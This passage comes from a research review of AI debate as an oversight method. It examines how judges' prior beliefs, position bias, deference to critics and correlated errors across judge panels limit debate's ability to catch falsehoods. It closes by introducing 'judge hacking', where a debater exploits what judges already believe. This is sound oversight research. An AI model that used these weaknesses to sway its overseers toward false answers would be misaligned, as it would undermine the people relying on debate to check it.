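None of the three studies measured override directly, because none had neutral readers rate which side deserved to win each debate. The share of initially wrong judges who stayed wrong is an upper limit on override, since some of them will have heard a poor case for the truth. That share was 55% for the debates about COVID-19 and 65% across Carro and colleagues' three samples. In each study, about 15% of the judges who started out right ended up wrong, so debaters defending falsehoods also won people over, though much less often than debaters defending the truth.

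Debate improved accuracy on average in both experiments, and judges were clearly not just voting for what they already believed. Debate helped least when judges were most confident in their first answer, and possibly when their wider beliefs favoured the false one. A developer can identify confident judges by asking them how confident they are, but a false general belief can be detected only if someone knows the truth about the topic and asks the right question before the debate.

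Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people would have weak priors. Their judges' average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100, yet judges who had started with a false belief were right only 44% of the time after the debate. On vaccines or climate change, people are likely to hold false general beliefs more strongly and to have arguments ready to defend them. The COVID-19 study chose a topic like that, but its claims were so loosely connected to the judges' wider views that it hardly tested those views. No experiment has yet combined a strongly held general belief with specific claims that follow from it.

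### How far these judges resemble trained overseers

A company that trained AI systems by debate would probably employ people who judged debates for weeks or months. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers come closest to this. They had time, practice, outside sources and good pay, but still deferred to the AI. The COVID-19 judges had some practice. After a round of consultancy sessions, they judged nearly nine debates each, at about 11 minutes per debate. Carro and colleagues' participants were told not to look anything up and judged only one debate, so they had no chance to learn what a dishonest debater sounds like.

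Experience might make professional judges better than these volunteers. They could learn to ask for sources, or to notice which objections a debater keeps avoiding. But experience could also give them a stronger prior, because after hundreds of debates they would know how often the AI is right and which kinds of answer usually win. The freelancers' results suggest that diligence alone won't protect judges from the effects of that prior.

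The debaters were also less challenging than the ones professional judges would face. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements they were assigned and had not been trained against these judges. A debater trained to win could choose a falsehood that the judge was already inclined to accept.

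## Experiments in which AI models judge debates

AI models would judge most debates in large-scale training, and they are also convenient for research on priors. Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from AI models, and they could give the same model a true belief in one run and a false one in the next. But it is less clear what it means for a model to hold a belief before a debate starts.

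### Four kinds of prior

The simplest prior is the answer a model gives on its own. It comes from the model's training, so researchers can't choose it. When Carro and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about the little-known technologies in their study, it picked the true statement about 85% of the time, which left few false beliefs for a debate to correct.

Researchers can also write a belief into the model's instructions. Carro and colleagues told each AI judge that its prior belief about the topic was either the true general statement or the false one. The judges' answers to specific questions matched the assigned belief 87% of the time, a much closer match than in the human experiments.

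Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas, which are descriptions of people for the model to imitate. Each persona included a human participant's age, education, politics and other details, along with that person's yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19.

The last method changes the model's internal activity. Carro and colleagues had small open models answer 50 science questions in the role of, for example, an astronomer or someone with a lifelong fear of flying. They averaged the activity inside the model, subtracted its average activity when it answered as an ordinary assistant, and so obtained a direction associated with the persona. While the model judged debates, they kept its activity along that direction above a minimum:

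h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the persona's direction, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity points in that direction. If ⟨h, v⟩ falls below the minimum τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

Using personas avoids telling the model what to believe, but it did not work well. Across three small models, answers matched the intended belief only 58% of the time, compared with 76% to 79% when the researchers also wrote the belief into the instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave false answers 26% of the time without a persona and 34% of the time with one meant to produce false answers. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, even personas meant to produce correct answers lowered accuracy from 72% to 62%, so the method seems to have damaged the model's knowledge.

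### Belief or obedience

Assigning a belief to a model may test how well it follows instructions and reveal little about how it revises beliefs. Carro and colleagues told their judges to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". The judges had to base their final verdict only on the assigned belief and the debate, not on general knowledge, but they could abandon that belief if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have found these instructions contradictory.

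Claude Sonnet 4 almost certainly knows that Concorde carried passengers. If it is instructed to judge a debate as someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never worked, it has to act as if it didn't know. A debater who mentions Concorde gives it no new information, and it has to guess whether a fact it was already ignoring counts as a strong reason. The instructions also don't specify how confident the judge should be in the assigned belief, so we can't use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should have changed its mind.

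A person with a false belief about supersonic aircraft is in a different position, because they may not have known about Concorde until it was mentioned. The results for assigned beliefs are therefore better evidence about AI judges that a developer has told to take a point of view than about AI judges that are mistaken.

### Judges with an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues collected about 200 verdicts for each model and each kind of belief, two per question because the judges read every debate in both orders. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

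| Judge | Grounded judges right, before and after | Erroneous judges right, before and after | Erroneous judges: wrong answers corrected | Erroneous judges: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 13 of 172 | 23 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 6 of 165 | 28 of 33 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 42 of 163 | 24 of 35 |
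| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 12 of 186 | 9 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 40 of 191 | 7 of 7 |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate moved both groups towards their assigned belief. Neither change was statistically significant, but the pattern is probably real. It was stronger when the judges answered a different question on the same topic after the debate. The figure for grounded judges then rose from 88.9% to 96.5%, and the figure for erroneous judges fell from 14.6% to 5.6%. The pattern also appeared in all seven sets of verdicts that judges gave before joining a panel, although most of those changes were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

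GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern even more clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, correcting about a fifth of its wrong answers, and GPT-4o corrected about a quarter. So debate can overcome an assigned belief in some models, but even these two kept most of their wrong answers.

The last column suggests that the erroneous judges were obeying their instructions. An erroneous judge that starts with the right answer has failed to apply its assigned belief. Across the five models, these judges abandoned the right answer after the debate in 91 of 113 cases (81%), compared with 28% among the people with false general beliefs in Carro and colleagues' experiments. The debaters had to argue from the general statements, so each debate made it obvious which answer fitted the judge's assigned belief. A judge trying to follow its instructions would then switch to that answer, whether or not it was true.

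For Claude, consultancy narrowed the accuracy gap between grounded and erroneous judges from 81 points to 54, whereas debate widened it. Grounded judges' accuracy fell from 92% to 75%, and erroneous judges' accuracy rose from 11% to 21%. Average accuracy did not improve, because the judge often just accepted whatever the consultant argued. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if accuracy also rises, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro after debate.

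A judge's confidence can also change when its verdict doesn't. When Gemini 3 Flash had a false belief, it rarely changed its answer after the debate, but its average confidence fell from 96 to 87. When its belief was true, its confidence fell by only one point. The arguments may have weakened the false belief without overturning it, but GPT-5.2 lost more confidence when its belief was true.

Confidence is also an unreliable guide to which of these judges' verdicts are correct. Before joining a panel, Claude and the other models were about 10 points more confident when their answer fitted their assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. Judges assigned a false belief were therefore less confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

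### Judges left with their own answers

The verdicts without an assigned belief are a better test of an AI judge's real prior. These counts also follow from Carro and colleagues' percentages:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
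| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude's fall of about six points was close to significant.

The models had little room to improve, which makes this result look much worse than the human ones. Together, they corrected 42 of their 115 wrong answers (37%), while people in the same researchers' experiments corrected 35% of theirs. The models abandoned only 5% of their right answers, compared with 16% for people, but they began with so many right answers that this loss cancelled out the gains and left their average accuracy unchanged. The comparison is rough because the counts for each model are small and the models judged the same debates. Still, it gives no reason to think that these AI judges stick to their mistakes more than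 people do.

GPT-5.2 was one of the best judges when it started from its own answers and the worst when it was assigned a false belief. The assigned belief may have changed the task, and GPT-5.2 may be good at working out which answer its task calls for. This seems more likely than GPT-5.2 simply being bad at revising beliefs, which should have made it do badly both times.

These figures also bear on whether AI judges favour the answer they would have given themselves. The five models kept 63% of their wrong answers after hearing a case for the truth. Keeping them may sometimes have been reasonable, since the models were usually right and some of the arguments for the truth may have been weak. The procedure may also have encouraged the models to keep their answers, because in the prompt for the final verdict Carro and colleagues repeat the judge's earlier answer and tell the judge to take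 it into account. A cleaner test would get the unaided answer from a separate copy of the model, so that the judge never sees it.

In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that AI judges can prefer their own writing, and called this self-enhancement bias. It should matter little when two copies of one model debate each other, because both write in the same style. A judge's preference for its own answer is a different bias, and it doesn't cancel out, because only one debater defends that answer.

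### Small models that favoured the first argument

The three small open models did worse. Without an assigned belief, Gemma fell from 72% to 48%, Llama from 74% to 63%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B from 68% to 59%, though only Gemma's fall was statistically significant.

Much of this came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 42% of the time when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

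Averaging over both orders stops this bias from favouring one answer, but it does not recover the judgement the model would have made without the bias. A judge that always picks the first argument will be right half the time, so debate will appear to have harmed a judge that started out 80% right and to have corrected a false belief in one that started out 20% right. Llama's results show how misleading the average can be. With a false belief in its instructions, its accuracy rose modestly after debate, from 25% to 33%, but it was right 46% of the time when the true argument came first and only about 19% of the time when it came second.

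Order affects larger models too. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had AI judges compare pairs of answers, then compare them again in the opposite order. The smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, changed its verdict 32% of the time, while models from the company MiniMax did so 12% to 15% of the time. The more accurate judges were swayed less by order and by harmless padding in an answer. If a study of priors shows each debate in only one order, researchers could easily mistake this bias for persuasion.

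When its instructions contained a false belief, Qwen2.5 lost accuracy whichever argument came first. Its accuracy fell from 45% to 22% when the true argument came first and to 5% when it came second. When the researchers also gave it a persona and altered its internal activity, it started with 31% of answers right and ended with 4%, correcting none of its wrong answers. Its confidence rose from 93 to 98.

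### Why the persona judges scored higher

Rahman and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion. GPT-4o judges with personas judged 78.5% of the COVID-19 claims correctly when the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when the debaters did not. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, and the human judges 70.1%. It seems odd that imitating people, half of them sceptical about vaccines or masks, would make a model more accurate than either those people or the model alone.

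The choice of model explains part of the conflict with Carro and colleagues' results. GPT-4o is the only judge to which both teams assigned beliefs, and Carro and colleagues also found that debate helped it, whether its assigned belief was true or false. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were the models whose false beliefs became stronger.

The false general statements that Carro and colleagues assigned to judges supported the false specific answers, whereas the assigned views on COVID-19 often had no bearing on the claim in dispute. The persona judges may have started with mostly correct answers, as GPT-4o would without a persona. The reported comparison covers only accuracy after the debates, so it can't show that the debates overcame a false prior.

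Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies differed in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode the models' knowledge. The prompts support this. Rahman and colleagues described the persona and then asked the judge to be "analytical and objective" and to determine the truth, but did not tell it to ignore its own knowledge.

In debates, the personas did not make AI judges agree more often with the people they were imitating. GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. For sceptics, agreement fell from 70.4% to 64.8%. People and persona judges were accurate enough that they would agree about 61% of the time even if they made their mistakes independently. The personas therefore reproduced very little of how these people judged debates.

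The gain of almost nine points over plain GPT-4o may have come from stricter rules about evidence rather than from the personas. Judges with personas were told to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a source's web address, and to challenge claims without proper citations. The judge without a persona had looser instructions about sources. Giving the stricter rules to a judge without a persona would test whether they explain the gain.

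### When the judge lacks information

Earlier experiments suggest that debate helps AI judges most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested judges who could not see the story the debaters were quoting. AI judges were right 48% of the time unaided, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. An AI judge with the full story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap. The AI judges' unaided answers were no better than guesses, so they had almost no prior belief to overcome.

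*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. When only the debaters could see the source text, debate again beat the judge's unaided answers. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate helped judges weaker than the debaters only slightly or not at all. The researchers suspected this was partly because developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates. Their strongest judge was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and training may have changed since then.

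Carro and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. Their debates supplied facts that were probably already in the AI judges' training data, so an unaided judge learned little, and a judge with a false belief had to revise it instead of filling a gap. People benefited, perhaps because the facts were new to them. This explanation fits the averages well, but it doesn't explain why the AI judges corrected their own wrong answers about as often as people did, unless the models lacked the facts on those questions.

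When a judge lacks information, developers can fix the problem with better quotations and sources. A false belief calls for a different remedy, because better quotations and sources may do little for a judge that has already read the relevant facts and still prefers the wrong answer.

### Checking the critic or deferring to it

A judge can also err by trusting a debater's statement too much. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One copy of a model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. Neither copy had to defend an answer it considered false. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

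The researchers scored judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
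| Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three judges checked the critic's objections. If the critic said that a program failed on some input, they worked out what the program would do with that input. The other two often summarised the critic's opinion and stopped checking, and the critic did not improve their scores. The gain for Qwen3.5 depended partly on the wording of the prompt and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

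In the three successful pairs, the critic was also better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, while in the other two they were about equally good. Deferring to a critic that is no better than the judge changes little, so this alone could explain why those two pairs showed no gains. With only five pairs, and both conditions failing in the same two, we can't tell whether checking makes a separate difference.

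In the experiment, debate reduced leanings that the judges had not been assigned. Before hearing any arguments, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash approved too many wrong solutions, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct ones. Adding a critic mainly helped the first two reject wrong solutions and helped Opus accept correct ones. The critic therefore did more than make judges more suspicious, which would have made Opus's judgments worse.

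Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. A judge who isn't persuaded by a sound objection may gain little from hearing more argument about it, at least when the debaters have not trained against that judge.

Even the judges that checked had an accuracy within about three points of the critic's. The critic's mistakes were mostly in approving wrong solutions, and a judge that shares the critic's mistaken belief will probably approve them too. Checking is also easier for code and puzzles, where the judge can work through an example from the transcript. In a dispute about whether the US Army is funding 3D-printed tissue, a judge without access to sources can only compare the debaters' statements with what it already believes.

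## Panels of judges and the problem of shared errors

A single judge may start out with a false belief, so Irving and colleagues suggested in the original debate paper that several judges take a majority vote. The vote corrects a judge's mistake only if most of the panel doesn't share it, so a panel helps less when its members tend to make the same mistakes.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each judge is right more than half the time and the judges make their mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as more judges join, approaching certainty. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 90% of the time.

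As *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) explains, the theorem also works in reverse. If judges are right even slightly less than half the time, adding more of them drives the majority's accuracy towards zero. In the human experiments of Carro and colleagues, people with a false general belief were right 44% of the time after a debate. Three such judges voting independently would reach the right verdict 41% of the time, and nine would reach it 36% of the time. A single judge is therefore better than a panel of nine on a topic where most available judges hold the false belief.

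The other condition, independence, is harder to meet. It requires that a judge be no more likely to get a question wrong when another judge has gotten it wrong. Judges who share a false prior violate this condition.

### How many votes a panel is worth

To measure dependence, researchers mark each judge's verdicts, 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer, and calculate the correlation between each pair of judges across many questions. The average over all pairs is ρ. It is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. The effective number of votes in a panel of n judges is then:

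effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. The share of judges who get a question wrong varies from question to question. If n judges err independently, the variance of that share is a single judge's variance divided by n. A correlation of ρ between judges' errors multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each judge's mistakes overlap with those of n − 1 others. The effective number of votes is the size of an independent panel with the same variance.

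Nine judges whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.44 have an effective number of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 2.0. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.3.

A shared prior can produce an even higher correlation by itself. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was right after a debate 93.4% of the time when its assigned belief was true and 8.1% of the time when it was false. Suppose a panel of nine such judges shares one outlook, which is true on half the topics and false on the other half, and nothing else links their mistakes. Their errors would correlate at 0.73, and the panel would provide only as much information as 1.3 independent votes.

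Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that the effective number doesn't predict how often the majority will be right, and doesn't mean that two judges could replace the nine. They also show that ρ can fall while the majority becomes less reliable, if the shared mistakes are concentrated in a small group of judges. For example, if four of the nine judges share a false belief, the other five may look independent of them, but one mistake among the five gives the wrong side a majority.

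### Measured correlations among AI judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's label as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes.

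Each of the nine models was wrong about a third of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have been wrong on the same pair, but they were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error rates, and their majority was right 94% of the time. The real panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

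Ambiguous pairs explained little of the judges' shared failure. Kohli's main simulation measured a pair's difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, and difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall. The problem also appeared on RewardBench, a collection of paired AI answers in which the better answer is already known. There the correlation was 0.44, the figure used in the worked example. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

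Rewording the prompt made almost no difference to the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it. Cleverer ways of combining the votes, including giving more weight to judges with a better record, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panels and independent ones. For six of the nine judges, dropping that judge alone would have made the majority vote on the sentence task more accurate.

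Choosing models from different developers reduced the correlation only slightly. On the sentence task, pairs from the same developer correlated at 0.44 and pairs from different developers at 0.39. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), on product labelling for online shops, reports a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel still did better than any of its members.

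Hossain and colleagues found that better judges can share more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of RewardBench questions, but their errors correlated at 0.56. The errors of ten judges built from five small open models, with two prompts each, correlated at only 0.21. Between a leading model and a small one, the average correlation was 0.07.

Votes are most correlated when they all come from one model. Yang and colleagues drew several verdicts from the same model, with some randomness in its output. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) points out that repeated sampling reproduces a model's errors consistently, so one mistake counted several times can look like a strong consensus.

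| Panel | Votes | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, repeated (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model, repeated (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models, RewardBench (Kohli) | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Nine models, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
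| Models and prompts for product data (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Six leading and five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In the training run by Kenton and colleagues, one unchanged model voted eight times on each exchange. If that judge resembled the models in the first two rows, its eight votes were equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 independent votes.

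The last row shows that a panel can have more effective votes and still be less accurate. On the RewardBench questions, the panel of eleven had more than twice as many effective votes as the three leading models in the third row, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time and theirs 93.3%. The weaker judges added independence but also made more mistakes. On a second set of questions, about the safety of AI answers, the leading models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel did better than they did, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Variety seems to help most when no judge is very good, which is the situation debate is meant for.

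A panel can also gain very little when its members are about as good as each other. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tried all ten possible three-judge juries from their five best small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

People may be more independent than models. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the task. This probably overstates their independence, because the majority's answer was treated as correct, even if it came from a shared false belief.

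None of these studies measured judges who had read a debate. Reading the same transcript could make judges more likely to make the same errors, for example when the honest debater leaves out the decisive point and every judge misses it.

### Human panels: voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested panels on debates. For the human panels, they took participants from three of their four debate experiments and formed 72 groups of three after the fact. The members of each group had read the same debate and answered before talking to anyone.

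Under simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any human arrangement in the study. Both increases were statistically significant.

Weighting votes by confidence contributed very little. With weighting, 33 of the 72 groups were right before the debate and 47 afterwards, compared with 31 and 45 under simple majority, so the gain was 14 groups either way. Simple majority voting did roughly as well as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Individual judges were right about 59% of the time after the debates, and three independent judges of that accuracy would reach a correct majority 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed. The low starting point also makes the gain look more impressive, as it did for single judges.

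In one experiment, discussion did not make judges more accurate. 127 people read a debate, answered, and then joined an online chat with one to three other judges and a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes. Before the chat 63.0% of them were right, and afterwards 62.2% were. Only 13 people changed their answer, six to the right one and seven to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. A developer who used confidence to decide which verdicts to keep would therefore keep more of them after a discussion, even though the discussion had not made them more accurate.

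Ten minutes of typing is a limited version of a court jury's deliberation. Longer deliberation might work differently, but these debates lack the presumption of innocence that seems to have helped some mock juries.

### AI panels

For the AI panels, Carro and colleagues assigned each judge a true or a false belief about the topic. Half the panels had one more judge with the true belief than with the false belief, and the other half had one more with the false belief. Most panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but the "varied" panels used five models from three developers. In this table, the rows for voting and forced consensus give the share of panels that were right, and the other rows give the share of individual judges that were right.

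| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 judges, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| 7 judges, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| 3 judges, confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| 7 judges, confidence-weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| 3 judges, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 judges, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
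| 7 judges, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 varied judges, free discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 varied judges, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of any of these panels, and seven judges did no better than three. But larger panels were unlikely to do better under this design, because the judges' verdicts mostly followed their assigned beliefs and the false side had the majority in half the panels. Unless the debates corrected many false beliefs, a panel of any size would have been right about half the time.

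Forcing the judges to agree lowered accuracy significantly. Of 386 panels, 24 went from a right majority to a wrong result and only five went the other way. However, Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree. About 16 panels did, which could account for up to two-thirds of the 24. A developer could treat a deadlock as a warning and send the debate to another panel, which would make forced consensus look less harmful.

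Laddha and colleagues also found that discussion hurt accuracy. Three small models gave verdicts on whether a solution was correct, then criticised each other's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. In every version, the panel was 0.7 to 3.3 points less accurate than its strongest member alone. Laddha and colleagues think a bare right-or-wrong verdict gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge who had been right.

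### Judges who join the majority

Discussion moved the Claude judges towards whichever answer most of their panel already held. In free discussion among three judges, accuracy rose from 3.9% after the debate to 15.3% after the discussion for judges with the false belief, but fell from 97.1% to 84.7% for those with the true belief. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

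Psychologists call a shift toward the majority's view conformity. It helps when the majority is right and hurts when it is wrong. Carro and colleagues set up equal numbers of each case, so average accuracy barely changed.

In panels of seven Claude judges, outnumbered judges with the true belief abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief abandoned a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. The difference was in the same direction in three-judge panels but was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive when the judges are all alike. That would be a problem for debate, which relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell. They also suggest that judges with the false belief may have followed their instructions more strictly. This second explanation seems more likely, given how closely these judges followed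 their instructions in the single-judge experiments.

In the varied panels of seven, the pattern reversed. Outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy by six points. This was the only arrangement of AI judges in which discussion significantly improved their accuracy.

The judges on varied panels were different models and had different personas, each made up of a religion, a race, a gender, a political affiliation and whether they had a disability. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which kind of variety produced the improvement. If it was the personas, a developer could get the benefit from one model with a few extra lines of instruction, but if it was the models, the developer would have to use several.

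The varied panels also began with more right answers, because their judges adopted the false beliefs less readily. After the debate, 58% of the judges on varied panels of seven were right, compared with 51% on the uniform ones. Conformity alone would raise accuracy, since more of the varied panels had a right majority. But conformity doesn't easily explain why right minorities held out better than wrong ones, so some of the benefit may be real persuasion. Carro and colleagues did not test voting among varied judges, which would need fewer resources than discussion and would show how much the discussion itself contributes.

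### Mixed panels of people and AI

People and models might make different mistakes, which would make a mixed panel equivalent to more independent votes. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Axel Abels and Tom Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and models outperformed groups of only people or only models.

Their own test was less encouraging. After reading a debate and answering, 105 people each joined a chat with two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposing answers. The participants weren't told they were talking to AIs. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, with nine people changing to the right answer and six to the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose by five points.

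For the person, this was more like a second debate than a jury's discussion. The two AI judges gave the same answer in only about a third of the rooms, so in the rest a majority vote would have matched the person's answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a mixed panel whose AI members judge freely.

The AI judges lost most of their gains from the debate during these chats. Those with the true belief had risen from 84% to 99% after the debate, then fell to 88%. Those with the false belief rose from 22% to 33%, then fell to 24%. People with a false belief ended at 42%, so they were still more open to correction than models told to hold one.

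### Who sits on the panel

Single Claude judges were right 93.4% of the time when they held a true belief and 8.1% of the time when they held a false one, so a panel's accuracy depends heavily on its composition. If two judges hold a true belief, one holds a false belief, and all three err independently, the majority is right about 88% of the time. The two judges with a true belief are both right 87.2% of the time (0.934 × 0.934). Exactly one of them is right 12.3% of the time, and the judge with a false belief is also right in 8.1% of those cases, which adds about one percentage point.

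With one grounded judge and two erroneous ones, the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 15%, so replacing one judge lowers it by 73 points. The panels that Carro and colleagues ran got similar results. They were right 95% of the time with a grounded majority and 12% of the time with an erroneous one.

Adding judges while keeping a majority of one does not help. The calculation gives 81% with four grounded judges and three erroneous ones, and 24% with three grounded and four erroneous. Both results are slightly less extreme than the smaller panel's, and their average is almost the same.

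The accuracy of human panels also depended on their composition, though less completely. After the debates, groups of three with a grounded majority were right by simple vote in 30 of 36 cases (83%), while groups with an erroneous majority were right in 15 of 36 (42%). This 42-point gap is wider than the 26-point gap between individual grounded and erroneous judges, so voting made the judges' beliefs matter more.

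Confidence weighting sometimes lets a correct minority outweigh the majority. In the panels of seven Claude judges, it raised accuracy after the debate from 21% to 43% when the majority was erroneous, but lowered it from 92% to 81% when the majority was grounded. However, the false beliefs in that experiment contradicted things the model probably knew, which may have made the judges who held them less sure. People who sincerely believe something false don't have that reason for doubt, and in the main human experiment the erroneous judges were slightly more confident than the grounded ones after the debate.

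Statistical safeguards have a similar limit. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that one corrupted judge can shift a panel's average score by any amount, and proposes a more robust average that tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. This method can't correct for a false belief held by most of the judges.

The make-up of a panel matters even when the judges don't disagree about the facts. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare answers written by models from the same four families. An answer received 6.7 points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges. In 18.5% of comparisons, changing the make-up of the panel produced a different winner from the one a balanced panel chose. This favouritism could decide a debate between models from different developers.

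A developer who draws judges at random from a large pool leaves composition to chance. A larger panel reduces the role of chance, and the verdict then follows whatever most of the pool believes. With the same two accuracy rates and independent errors, the majority would be right this often:

| Share of the pool that is grounded | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 64% | 72% |
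| 40% | 42% | 38% | 31% |

Adding judges to a panel helps if at least half the pool they come from is grounded, and does harm otherwise. A developer therefore needs to know what the judges in the pool believe about a topic before deciding how many of them to hire.

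## Whether debaters exploit a judge's leanings

If a panel's verdict depends heavily on who sits on it, a debater can gain by finding out what the judges believe. It could then engage in judge hacking, either by defending the answer they already favour or by arguing in a way that sways them whether or not the answer is true.

### Choosing the side the judge favours

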